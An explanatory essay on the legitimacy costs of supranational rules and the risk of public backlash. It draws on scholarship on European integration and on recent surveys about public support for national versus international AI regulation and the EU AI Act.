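# Supranational AI rules and public opinion: legitimacy, backlash and the lessons of European integration

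## What makes a supranational rule legitimate, and what does it cost to lose that?

A supranational rule is made by a body above the state and binds all the body's members, including those that voted against it. The European Union (EU), which has 27 member states, is the main source of such rules today. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Some governments and researchers want global bodies to make binding rules for frontier AI, the most capable current models.

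Common rules are appealing when a problem crosses borders, but they carry a risk that scholars of European integration have discussed for decades. If a body that voters cannot easily remove imposes a rule they do not want, they may stop believing that it has any right to rule them, and then evade its rules, press for their repeal or withdraw their country from it. Nobody can say how often this happens without first defining legitimacy and specifying which public the rule is supposed to have offended.

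### The right to rule and the belief in it

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of "legitimacy" that are easily confused in arguments about international bodies. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, whatever anyone believes. It has sociological legitimacy, or public legitimacy, if people widely believe that it has that right and that they should obey it, even when they dislike a decision. People who disagree about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are usually disagreeing about the right itself, not about how many people believe in it. Buchanan and Keohane nevertheless hold that public belief matters, because in a democratic age international bodies thrive only if democratic publics regard them as legitimate.

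Public legitimacy therefore differs from popularity. A club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has a reason to follow even a rule she thinks silly. Max Weber, the German sociologist who developed the descriptive concept of legitimacy, thought that a social order is more stable when it rests on belief in its legitimacy than when it rests on self-interest or habit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) recounts. The German political scientist Scharpf (2007) argues in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* that governments need legitimacy when their decisions are unwelcome, because without it they must rely on surveillance and punishment, which are expensive and illiberal.

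An institution can have a good claim to normative legitimacy and still be seen as illegitimate by much of the public. In 1993 the United Nations Security Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia to try people accused of crimes in the Yugoslav wars. The tribunal had a lawful mandate, and Milanović (2016), in *The Impact of the ICTY on the Former Yugoslavia*, thinks it exceptionally unlikely that domestic courts would have successfully prosecuted the senior leaders it tried. That is a good case for normative legitimacy, though not a conclusive one, since Buchanan and Keohane deny that legal pedigree is enough by itself. But Ljubojević, in *Frames of Acceptance of International Criminal Justice in Serbia*, cites a 2011 survey in Serbia in which 71% had a negative attitude to the tribunal and more than half described it in terms such as biased, political or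 illegal.

### Whose wishes, what process, what results

Most writing on the EU uses two terms from Scharpf's older work to describe what might make a body legitimate, in either sense. Input legitimacy comes from citizens taking part, chiefly through elections, and from decisions that respond to their wishes. Output legitimacy comes from rules that solve the problem. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process that turns input into output. It depends on whether officials do their work competently and openly, answer for it, and give different interests a fair hearing.

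Some of these sources of legitimacy substitute for one another better than others. A body with little citizen participation may make up for it with good results, and participation can partly excuse mediocre results. Schmidt argues that good process cannot make up for a lack of either, because it is hard to persuade the public that a well-run consultation compensates for a bad policy or for having had no say. Bad process reduces legitimacy even when the policy is good, since corruption or bias casts doubt on both the participation and the results. Schmidt does not test this theory on opinion data, but it gives reason to doubt that more transparency and consultation could make an unwanted rule legitimate.

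The EU's weak point is input legitimacy. Scharpf argues that, compared with a national democracy, it lacks a strong common identity and Europe-wide parties that compete for power, among other things, so its claim to obedience must rest more on results. Whether this amounts to a "democratic deficit" is disputed. A body that depends more on results has less to fall back on when they disappoint, or when people do not agree that there was a problem to solve.

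### How goodwill drains away

The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, people's approval of particular decisions, from diffuse support, a lasting "reservoir" of goodwill towards the system that lets them put up with decisions they oppose. This goodwill is why one bad decision seldom ruins an institution. Public legitimacy is one form of diffuse support. Someone who detests a new tax, for example, may still think that parliament was entitled to levy it.

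Diffuse support may, however, change over a long period as people's verdicts on a series of decisions spill over onto the system itself, as Easton (1975) argues in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*. At first, people who lose blame the decision or the politicians who took it. After several losses they start to see the pattern as evidence about the institution, and replacing the politicians no longer satisfies them. Writing just after the Watergate scandal brought down President Nixon, Easton wondered whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents, a shift he thought could be politically traumatic. It presumably matters a good deal whether the same people lose every time, because when losses rotate, most people have some victories to set against them.

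The Yugoslav tribunal is a rough example. Disapproval of it among Kosovo Serbs rose from 57% in 2007 to 87% in 2012. In that period, the tribunal convicted senior Serb officials of crimes against Albanians and acquitted Albanian defendants accused of crimes against Serbs. Satisfaction among Kosovo Albanians rose from 69% to 82% over the same years. Milanović attributes both shifts to the tribunal's judgments. But he warns that nobody polled people immediately before and after a given judgment, and that distrust of the court and dislike of its findings probably reinforce each other.

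That warning reflects the general difficulty of telling specific and diffuse support apart in a survey, though the two are easy to distinguish in theory. Easton himself quotes two political scientists, Citrin and Elkins, who found that measures of political trust "are strongly colored by evaluations of incumbent authorities". A respondent who says she does not trust the EU may mean that it has no right to rule her, or only that she is annoyed about a recent decision.

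### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near monopoly on proposing EU laws. National governments nominate the commissioners and the European Parliament approves them as a group; voters do not elect them. Under the usual procedure, the Commission sends its proposal to the Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and to the Council of the European Union, where a minister from each national government sits. Both can amend the proposal, and both must accept the same text before it becomes law.

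The Council of the European Union adopts about 80% of EU legislation by qualified majority, as it explains in *Qualified majority*. At least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) must vote in favour, and those states must hold at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. Blocking a law takes at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy could not do it alone, even though they have about 47% of the EU's people.

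After the vote, a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets an aim that each state has to write into national law. With either kind of law, legislators may let the Commission fill in or update technical detail through delegated and implementing acts, and may rely on standards bodies to work out what compliance means in practice. This is the most technocratic part of the process, because experts and officials make most of the decisions and few voters hear of them. National authorities and courts then do most of the enforcement. The Commission enforces rules directly against firms in only a few fields, including competition law and, under the AI Act, the rules for providers of general-purpose AI models. If a member state fails to apply a law, the Commission can take that state to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines.

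An ordinary treaty binds only the states that ratify it, whereas an EU law also binds governments that voted against it, because they earlier consented to the voting rule. A treaty usually creates duties between states, and its effect on citizens depends on national law. EU law can give people and firms rights that they can enforce in national courts (direct effect), and it takes precedence over conflicting national law (supremacy). Scharpf notes that governments did not foresee how boldly the Court would establish these doctrines. A state that regrets a treaty can often withdraw from that treaty alone, but one that regrets an EU law must persuade the others to change it, negotiate an opt-out (a legal right not to apply it), or leave the union.

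Some unwelcome rules come from court rulings rather than votes. In 2005 the Court struck down an Austrian regulation that required foreign applicants for medical degrees to show they could have got a place at home. Austria had introduced it because German students, facing strict limits in Germany, were applying in large numbers. Afterwards the German share of applicants reached 60% at some Austrian universities. Austria responded by limiting admissions from abroad to 25%, and the Commission started new proceedings. Scharpf considers this kind of rule-making more worrying than the Council's, because elected politicians can hardly ever reverse it. Only an amendment ratified by every member state can overturn the Court's interpretation of the EU's founding treaties.

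### Four meanings of "against public opinion"

It is common to hear that the EU has acted "against the will of the people". The phrase can describe four different situations.

A rule can pass by qualified majority even if most people across the union oppose it and every government votes as most of its own citizens wish. Suppose that slightly more than half of the people in states with 65% of the union's population want the rule, and nobody elsewhere does. The rule passes with the support of about a third of the union's citizens (0.65 × 0.5). Opinion is never distributed so neatly, and governments often depart from their voters' views, so only a survey of the whole union can settle whether most people oppose a rule.

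A second possibility is that most people in the union favour the rule, but the majority in one country opposes it and the other governments outvote that country's minister. From Brussels this looks like democracy working, while from the outvoted country it looks like foreigners overruling a national majority. Which view people take depends on whether they see the union as a community whose majority may bind them, which is the common identity that Scharpf finds missing.

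In other cases the opponents are a minority everywhere, but they care a great deal. Scharpf (1998) distinguishes two ideas of government by the people, one based on the widest possible agreement among those affected and the other on what the majority prefers. A rule that 70% mildly like and 15% cannot bear meets the majority standard but not the consensual one. Averages hide such conflicts. A poll of all Kosovo would have found broad satisfaction with the Yugoslav tribunal, because Albanians are the great majority there, even though 87% of Serbs disapproved. Intense minorities also matter out of proportion to their numbers, since they are the most likely to protest, go to court or change their vote.

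Lastly, public opinion may turn against a rule after adoption, even if nobody was overridden when lawmakers voted, because people change their minds or notice the rule only when it affects them. The EU is poorly equipped for this because repeal needs a Commission proposal and new majorities. Scharpf observes that a law can stay in force even if most member states and most of the Parliament would not pass it now. States that joined late are in an even harder position, because they had to accept all existing EU law as a condition of entry.

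### What counts as a legitimacy cost

A legitimacy cost is a fall in public legitimacy caused by a rule or by the way a body made it, together with the effects on compliance and support. If people complain about a rule but still accept the body's authority, the rule has reduced only specific support. Establishing a legitimacy cost requires evidence that belief in the body's right to rule has fallen, and some reason to think that this rule caused the fall.

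Surveys of trust are the most direct evidence. Scharpf (2014), in *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap*, reports that average trust in the EU fell from 57% to 33% between September 2007 and the end of 2012, while distrust rose from 32% to 57%. But this happened during an economic crisis, and the figures alone cannot separate anger at EU decisions from anger at unemployment. Stated beliefs also don't predict behaviour very well.

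Scharpf is more willing to accept falling turnout and the rise of radical parties as signs of lost legitimacy, because votes are behaviour. But these signs need not move with trust. Turnout in European Parliament elections barely changed between 2009 (about 43%) and 2014 (about 42.5%), although trust collapsed over those years.

Legitimacy is meant to make people obey, so non-compliance is the most direct consequence of losing it, but people may also obey out of fear or self-interest. Serbia arrested and handed over 46 suspects to a tribunal that most of its public disliked, which Ljubojević attributes to the EU making cooperation a condition of progress towards membership. Compliance can thus be good even with very little public legitimacy, as long as the incentive lasts. Once compliance slips, it may keep slipping. Research on tax evasion, cited by Scharpf, indicates that people become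 less willing to obey when they see others disobey and get away with it.

Repeal and exit are the easiest events on the list to identify, but perhaps the hardest to interpret. Legislators may repeal a rule because it failed, it was expensive or an industry lobbied against it, even if people still accept their right to make it. The United Kingdom is the only member state to have left the EU, and it did so for many reasons.

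National governments enforce most EU rules, so voters tend to punish them rather than the EU. When BSE, or mad cow disease, spread to German herds around 2001, Germany committed to destroying 400,000 cattle. After violent protests and some recovery in the beef market, it killed about 80,000. National governments had to call out the police, and two national ministers resigned, although Scharpf judged that the EU had badly mishandled the affair. A survey that asked only about trust in the EU could have missed most of the damage.

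## Why might rules made above the nation state provoke a backlash?

Anger at a supranational rule does not always reach the body that made it, as in the mad cow crisis, and resentment can fade out at several other points before it becomes a backlash, meaning organised resistance that aims to reverse a rule, weaken the body that made it or leave that body. The argument that such rules provoke a backlash has six steps:

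1. Constraint: a common rule stops a member state from doing what it would otherwise do.
2. Notice: voters become aware of the rule or of its effects.
3. Dislike: many voters object to it, or a few object strongly.
4. Blame: they hold the supranational body responsible, and not only their own government.
5. Mobilisation: a party or movement turns the grievance into votes, protests or lawsuits.
6. Consequence: people or states stop complying, legislators repeal the rule, or the country leaves.

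A supranational rule may impose no constraint if it only requires what most countries already do, or if the country that objects most has an opt-out. Voters probably notice such rules less often than people who work on EU policy assume. Moravcsik (2006) argues in *What can we learn from the Collapse of European Constitutional Project?* that voters lack the time and motivation to deliberate about EU politics because so few EU issues are salient to them. Those who do notice a rule may like it, as most travellers presumably liked the end of mobile roaming surcharges in 2017.

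People may blame either their national government or the EU for a rule they dislike. *Public perceptions and misperceptions of political authority in the European Union* (Stoeckel, Mérola and colleagues, 2023) cites Hobolt and Tilley's finding that in most policy areas people see more authority at the national level than in the EU. However, national politicians can shift blame to the EU. *Misinformedness about the European Union* (Partheymüller, Kritzinger and Plescia, 2022) describes a "blame game" in which they obscure their own part in EU decisions and present the results as outside interference. To become a backlash, even a grievance against Brussels needs a party or movement that expects to gain from it. Public mobilisation may still have little effect, because the government wins a concession, the issue fades or leaving would cost too much.

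Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps has a 70% chance of happening once the one before it has happened. All six would then happen only about 12% of the time (0.7⁶), so backlash could be rare even if each step is likely. But the steps do not always come in this order. A party may look for a rule to campaign against, so that mobilisation comes first and leads people to notice the rule and assign blame. Governments may also retreat because they expect trouble, in which case the consequence comes before anyone has mobilised.

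### From permissive consensus to constraining dissensus

Older theories of European integration gave voters little role. Neofunctionalists, starting with Ernst Haas in the 1950s, argued that integration was driven partly by interest groups that found European institutions more useful than national ones. The other driver was "spillover", in which a common policy in one field creates problems that push governments towards common policies in others. Intergovernmentalists argued that integration resulted from bargains among governments, which in Moravcsik's version pursue mainly economic interests.

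For several decades this omission did little harm. Most people knew little about integration and vaguely approved of it, so their leaders could agree more or less what they liked. Political scientists called this a "permissive consensus". Hooghe and Marks (2009), in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration*, argue that a "constraining dissensus" has replaced it. Since about the time of the Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, elections and referendums have brought Europe into mass politics, and leaders who negotiate in Brussels have had to worry about what their voters will accept.

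The theory is called postfunctionalism because it holds that integration need not follow the most efficient path. In Hooghe and Marks's account, people's views on where authority should lie depend on efficiency (which level of government handles a problem best), distribution (who gains and who loses) and identity (who belongs to the community that decides), and none of these reduces to the others. Identity matters most. A strong national identity leads people to oppose the EU mainly when it is exclusive, as when someone sees herself as French and not as European at all.

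Most of the time, exclusive identity does not affect public opinion. *Is liberal intergovernmentalism regressive?* (Hooghe and Marks, 2019) restates the conditions under which it does. The economic implications of an issue must be hard to see, its implications for the community must be obvious, and mass organisations must debate it in public instead of leaving it to specialised interest groups. A rule on accounting standards meets almost none of these conditions, because firms can work out what it will cost them and only lobbyists discuss it. A rule on who may settle in a country meets all three easily.

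Whether discontent matters then depends on party competition. Hooghe and Marks (2019) point out in *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century* that civil servants, ministers and interest groups would by default settle most European questions among themselves. A question leaves that closed setting only if someone can politicise it. Mainstream parties, which often disagree internally about Europe, have a reason to keep quiet, while nationalist parties do not. Where the voting system lets new parties win seats easily, opponents of integration tend to found or join one. In Britain, where it does not, the conflict split the existing parties, and a prime minister called a referendum.

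There is strong evidence that European integration has become an issue in mass politics. Hooghe and Marks count 22 referendums on European reform over 25 years, of which governments lost 11. In the 14 largest western European member states, the mainstream parties' average share of the vote fell from 72.5% in the late 1990s to 54.5% in 2018. This decline is weaker evidence for the backlash argument than the referendums are, because Hooghe and Marks attribute the nationalist challenge to European integration and immigration together, and there was a deep recession in the same period.

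### How much does the discontent change?

Philippe Schmitter, who helped to develop neofunctionalism, did not dispute that integration had become controversial. Neofunctionalists had expected controversy, but they thought an aroused public would defend the common rules against national politicians. In *On the Way to a Post-Functionalist Theory of European Integration*, Schmitter (2009) recalls another failed expectation, that large numbers of Europeans would move to other member states and defend European institutions there. West Europeans mostly stayed where they were, apart from some professionals and buyers of second homes. Schmitter also observes that parties are weaker than they once were, and that Hooghe and Marks's theory leaves out regional politics, where he thinks local parties have been gaining autonomy. If parties have a looser hold on voters, mobilisation may depend on short-lived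 movements and single campaigns, which would make backlash harder to predict.

European integration has since gained some of the defenders it lacked. By 2019 Hooghe and Marks could point to rising votes for green and social-liberal parties in five countries and to mass pro-EU demonstrations in Britain. Politicisation can therefore produce support as well as resistance, which the six steps leave out.

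Moravcsik objects that the backlash has little effect on policy. In a 2018 article that Hooghe and Marks quote and answer, he argues that populists rarely win general elections, referendums or European elections, and that the few who do soon soften their opposition to the EU. In his view, governments endorse nationalism in words but keep cooperating where their interests require it. He also thinks hostility to immigration is not new, since majorities in nearly all rich countries have opposed immigration for decades.

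Hooghe and Marks reply that by 2018 populist nationalists were winning at least 10% of the vote in 15 of the 28 member states, and that within ten years they had entered, propped up or brought down governments in eight. In Germany, where other parties refused to govern with them, their seats left fewer possible coalitions. Immigration had become more salient, whatever had happened to the level of opposition to it. Hooghe and Marks also object that Moravcsik has stretched his theory to public opinion and party politics, which his original account left out for simplicity.

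Brexit did not follow either of the options that Moravcsik considered viable for Britain, which were to reverse course and renegotiate its position or to leave in form while staying as close as possible to existing policy. Britain left the single market and the customs union. In his favour, no second country has left, and Alexis Tsipras, who came to power in Greece in 2015 by attacking the terms of its bailout, ended up defending its membership of the euro. Hooghe and Marks acknowledge that they did not predict Brexit either, and claim only to have anticipated the tensions behind it. Their theory allows outcomes from no change to disintegration, so it is hard to think of an event that would refute it. It is a better guide to which issues will cause conflict than to how the conflict will end.

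### Would more democracy help?

If people turn against the EU because they cannot control it, giving voters more control should prevent backlash. Whether this would work depends on an older dispute about the democratic deficit, the charge that voters have too little control over EU decisions.

Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of regulation, argued in the 1990s that the EU is mainly a regulator and that some regulation is better kept away from elections. Politicians who face voters every few years are tempted to break long-term promises, for example by letting inflation rise or rescuing a failing local firm. An independent body does not need votes, so firms and citizens can rely on its promises. Majone wanted such bodies to give reasons for their decisions and to answer to courts. He limited this argument to rules that can leave nearly everyone better off. Decisions that take from some people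 to give to others, he thought, belong with elected majorities.

The European Central Bank illustrates both Majone's argument for independent institutions and its limit. In 2012 the bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Borrowing costs in Italy and Spain fell, although the bank never bought any bonds under the scheme that backed the promise. A finance minister facing an election could hardly have reassured investors at so little expense. But the promise also shifted risk between creditor and debtor countries, so it was partly a decision about who pays, and by Majone's own reasoning that part needed a democratic mandate.

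In a 2002 article, Moravcsik defended the EU against the charge that it is undemocratic. He argued that voters already have a say through their governments and the European Parliament, and that EU laws need broad agreement to pass. In his account, the EU taxes and spends little, and it is most powerful in fields such as trade and central banking, where national democracies also rely on experts insulated from political pressure. Health care, schools, pensions, policing and taxes, which voters care about most, remain largely national.

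This indirect control requires governments to heed opinion at home when they act in Brussels. Wratil, in *Governing Europe for the people*, found that they do so when they negotiate and vote on EU laws. On left–right questions, they respond more strongly in countries with majoritarian electoral systems, and most strongly when a national election is near. This is good evidence for Moravcsik, though control that peaks before elections must be looser between them. Indirect control also does nothing for voters whose minister is outvoted, or who object to a court ruling such as the one on Austria's medical schools. Bellamy and Kröger (2015), in *Beyond a Constraining Dissensus*, attribute the problem to a "democratic disconnect" rather than a deficit in the EU's own institutions, and look to national parliaments to make EU policy a normal part of domestic politics.

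In a 2006 reply to Majone and Moravcsik, Andreas Føllesdal and Simon Hix pointed out that people often work out what they want by hearing rival parties argue, so a policy that no party contests will have low salience whatever is at stake. Moravcsik therefore cannot treat low salience as a sign that voters are content. In a national democracy, someone who dislikes the government's policy can vote for the opposition and remain loyal to the state. The EU has no visible opposition of that kind, so a voter who wants a different policy may conclude that she has to oppose the EU itself.

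In Germany, the main parties broadly supported the eurozone rescues, which left voters who objected without a large party to turn to. In 2013 some of the objectors founded Alternative for Germany, which attacked the euro itself and not just the terms of the loans. It won 94 seats in the 2017 federal election, though by then it was campaigning mostly on immigration. In Spain, by contrast, a new left-wing party, Podemos, opposed much the same crisis policies but called for more European integration. Agreement among the main parties seems to leave an opening for anti-EU parties, but who fills it depends on other factors.

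European party groups tried a modest version of Føllesdal and Hix's remedy in 2014, when they named candidates for Commission president before the European Parliament election. Turnout barely changed. It rose in 2019, but national governments then passed over all the lead candidates, so the remedy has not been tested much.

### What people wrongly believe about the EU

That dispute is about how democratic the EU is, and many voters are mistaken about the basic facts. In February 2019, three months before a European Parliament election, Stoeckel and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people in each of France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. They asked about the election of the Parliament and the powers of the Commission, using an opt-in online panel with quotas for sex, age, education and region.

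| Statement | Correct | Wrong | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters directly elect members of the European Parliament (true) | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| The Commission can issue new laws when most of the Parliament objects (false) | 51% | 22% | 27% |
| The Commission can issue new laws when most member states object (false) | 35% | 40% | 25% |

Knowledge of the EU varies between countries. LSE's *What do Europeans know about the EU before they go to the polls?* (2019) reports that 76% of Poles but only 44% of Germans knew that voters elect the European Parliament directly.

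Stoeckel and colleagues counted a neutral answer as correct on the Parliament question but wrong on the member states question, which explains part of the difference between 22% and 40%. The belief behind the 40% figure also has some basis in fact. The Commission cannot pass ordinary legislation without the Council, but it can adopt some implementing acts, including approvals of genetically modified crops, when more governments oppose than support them, as long as the opponents fall short of a qualified majority. A respondent who answered from a vague memory of such a case would count as misinformed.

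People with more interest in politics were less likely to answer "don't know", but on the Commission's powers they were more likely to be wrong as well as right. Respondents who saw themselves only as nationals of their country were less likely to know the correct answer to all three questions, and tended to think the EU less democratic than it is.

Misperceptions about the EU among people with an exclusive national identity do not seem to come simply from knowing less about politics. Stoeckel and colleagues also asked about matters that do not touch on the EU's authority, such as the size of the national parliament and the interval between European elections. Exclusive identity made little difference there, although it went with a slightly lower chance of naming the Commission's president. The survey covers a single moment, so it cannot show whether identity shapes beliefs about the EU or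 the reverse. Stoeckel says in the University of Exeter's *Euroskeptics more likely to think of the EU as less democratic* (2023) that populist parties can exploit such misperceptions or create them.

False beliefs about the EU matter more to the backlash argument if the people who hold them also want to leave. In April 2019, Partheymüller and colleagues asked 16,523 people in eight countries five factual questions about the EU, how sure they were of each answer, and how they would vote in a referendum on membership. People who were wrong and unsure tended to be undecided or to say they would not vote, while those who were wrong and confident were more likely to support leaving. Support for leaving was above 40% in the most extreme group, compared with 10% to 24% overall in the eight countries. After controls for trust, identity and other attitudes, a one-unit rise in confidence among the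 least accurate respondents went with about 3.5 percentage points more support for leaving. The effect is modest, and Partheymüller and colleagues accept that dislike of the EU may cause the false beliefs.

Those errors were not especially hostile to the EU either. Confidently mistaken respondents were more likely than others to think that the elected Parliament has the right to propose laws, which makes the EU sound more democratic than it is. So wanting to leave may go with overconfidence, or a general distrust of the establishment, rather than any particular false belief about Brussels. Propaganda seems to fit British views on the cost of membership better. Before the 2016 referendum, the Leave campaign advertised a contribution of £350 million a week, a gross figure that the statistics authority criticised, as Stoeckel, Lyons and Reifler (2021) recount in *Public misperceptions of European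 integration in the UK*. But they found that Remain voters also overestimated the cost, though by less than Leave voters.

A backlash based on a false belief can lower the EU's public legitimacy as much as one based on a true belief. If voters took their country out of the EU because they misunderstood the Council, the country would still have left. The EU does not lose its normative legitimacy, or right to rule, because people are wrong about its procedures, but it is a separate problem that so few people can follow them.

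It is harder to tell whether the rule caused the loss of support. Someone who already believed in 2019 that the Commission could override every government did not get that idea from a law passed in 2024. A new rule may still make that belief matter by giving her a reason to care who decides, and then the rule is responsible for some of the loss. For consistency, errors that flatter the EU should be treated the same way. Stoeckel and colleagues suspect that people who feel European often get the answers right because the right answers are agreeable to them, and goodwill of that sort is no better founded than the hostility.

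It helps to ask whether people would still object to a rule if they knew how it was made. A voter who thinks that commissioners overruled her government might drop her complaint on learning that at least 15 governments had to vote for the rule. Or she might answer that other countries' ministers have no more right to overrule hers than commissioners do. In that case she understands the EU well enough and objects to majority voting among states.

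## Do people oppose supranational AI rules?

A voter who objects to majority voting among states can object to any EU law, whatever it requires. But most backlash requires a rule whose content many people dislike, and surveys show little sign that people dislike AI regulation. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more. Earlier that year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought their government had done too little to regulate AI. Many governments have lately pushed for lighter rules to encourage innovation, but AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) found much less enthusiasm for deregulation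 among citizens of six countries.

People who want more regulation could still prefer national rules, and their support for regulation could weaken once they learn what it would cost them.

### An experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested whether people prefer national or international AI rules. The survey company Dynata ran their experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country and quotas for age, gender and education.

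The researchers used a conjoint experiment, a method also used in market research to learn which product features matter to buyers. If a pollster asks people separately about safety, innovation, national control and international cooperation, many will say they want all four. In a conjoint experiment, people instead choose between two complete packages with features set at random. Because the combinations are random, any feature that makes people more likely to choose a package must have that effect by itself, not because it tends to come with something else they like.

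Each package in this experiment was a proposal for regulating AI at either the national or the international level. It would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", and either government authorities or technology firms would develop it. Respondents saw two proposals side by side, picked one, and rated each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

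Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals aimed at innovation. Because one proposal in each pair had to win, that is a split of about 56% to 44%. This somewhat understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs. When the purposes differed, respondents must have chosen safety roughly 60% of the time (a gap of 12 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 21 points). The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large, or by the same arithmetic roughly 53% to 47% when the proposals differed.

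These averages hide differences between countries. The table also gives each country's average agreement, from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation.

| Country | Needs regulation | Purpose | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but not significantly | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
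| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

People in the two leading AI powers were the least keen on international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg see a parallel in trade and environmental policy, where public preferences tend to follow a country's competitive position. Support for international rules was strongest for military AI, which crosses borders most obviously. For AI in the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms.

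In a comparison they had not preregistered, Lundgren and Tallberg set 1,632 "elite" respondents, with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, against 6,446 people with none of the three. The elite respondents' preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The groups did not differ significantly on national against international rules, where people who see supranational government as a project of the educated classes would have expected the largest gap. If officials and ministers think more like the elite respondents, the rules they negotiate may favour innovation more than most people would like.

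This is the best available evidence that people do not mind AI rules from above the state, but it is weaker than it looks because "international" regulation could mean an ordinary treaty as well as a supranational rule. Respondents who disagreed that their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduces its sovereignty were practically indifferent to international AI rules. They might have opposed them if the proposal had said that other countries could overrule theirs.

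Many of the preferences also seem loosely held. Respondents chose the first proposal on the screen 56% of the time. The preference for international rules was nearly 3 points stronger in the field people considered last than in the one they considered first, a difference about as large as the average preference. Some respondents may have been working out their view as they answered. The order of the proposals does not bias the estimates, because the researchers balanced the features across the two positions. The results were slightly stronger among the 61% of respondents who passed a demanding attention check.

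The choice between safety and innovation did not state a trade-off either. Respondents were not told that protecting people from harm would mean fewer or later products, and it is hard to be against protection from harm. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to reduce this problem by describing the benefits of AI at about the same length as the risks. They also warn that regulation out of line with public preferences may be contested and poorly implemented. Their experiment did not measure obedience or protest, so this warning relies on earlier research about other institutions.

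### Do people agree with the AI Act's risk classes?

People can want AI regulation but dislike the version the EU adopted. The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans those with "unacceptable" risk, sets mandatory requirements for "high-risk" systems, and mostly leaves "minimal-risk" systems to voluntary codes. Lima, Gasiola and colleagues (2026) examined whether laypeople sort AI systems the same way in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*.

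Researchers wrote one-sentence descriptions of 48 AI systems, of which the EU's AI Act bans 10, treats 26 as high-risk and treats 12 as minimal-risk. They then analysed answers from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Each participant read four randomly chosen descriptions and rated, from 0 to 6, how much risk each system posed to thirteen rights and values, such as health, personal data and democracy. Participants then said whether authorities should ban the system, regulate it "in some way" or leave it alone.

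Participants' answers varied little across the Act's risk classes. They rated almost all the systems as moderately risky, and the gap between banned and minimal-risk systems was always less than one point on the seven-point scale. Most wanted regulation for systems in all three classes, including a program that summarises books. Few wanted bans, even on uses that the Act prohibits, such as inferring students' emotions during class or estimating from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime. Around one in four would ban some of the prohibited systems. Answers were similar in all four countries, including the United States, which has no equivalent law.

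The Act forbids some uses that most participants would allow if they were regulated, and leaves unregulated many that they would regulate. A 2020 Commission consultation had already found disagreement about whether mandatory requirements should apply only to high-risk systems, with 55% of the businesses that replied in favour, compared with 39% of citizens. However, Lima and colleagues note that only 406 citizens took part and that they had volunteered, so they may not resemble the wider public.

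The study probably overstates the disagreement. Unsure participants had an easy middle answer, because regulating something "in some way" can mean anything from requiring a label to requiring a licence. Participants also judged each system separately, without having to prioritise among them, and nobody told them what it would cost to apply the Act's requirements to a book summariser.

The lack of support for bans is even less certain. The Act prohibits, for example, AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. Lima and colleagues left the harm out of their description because mentioning it might have pushed participants towards a ban, and they acknowledge that the omission could explain some of the result. A voter who heard about a real victim might well want a ban. The study also did not ask whether the EU was the right body to make these rules, so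 its results concern dislike of a rule's content and reveal little about the EU's public legitimacy.

### Do people trust the body that makes the rules?

Most people are not suspicious of experts and officials in general, so public distrust is not a reason to avoid a technocratic AI regulator. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey of 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. In all eleven countries, a majority supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images). Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. The survey ran in 2024 and 2025, before the argument over frontier AI safety intensified in 2026. American opinion was similar in October 2026, when respondents to a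 Navigator Research poll trusted independent experts from outside government and the AI industry more than anyone else to regulate AI.

People trust the EU to regulate AI about as much as they trust their own country to do so. A median of 53% of adults in 25 countries trust the EU to regulate AI effectively and 34% do not, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). In the nine EU member states surveyed, the median was 54%. The median for trust in people's own country was 55%, as IT-Online reports from the same survey. Far fewer people trust the United States (37%) or China (27%), although most member states of a future global body would presumably have to accept both as partners.

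Trust varies widely within the EU. Around seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU on AI, but only about four in ten Greeks and Italians did. Greeks trusted their own country even less, at 22%, the lowest figure in the survey. People who think badly of their own government may find supranational rules more acceptable by comparison, and campaigns to bring powers home less appealing.

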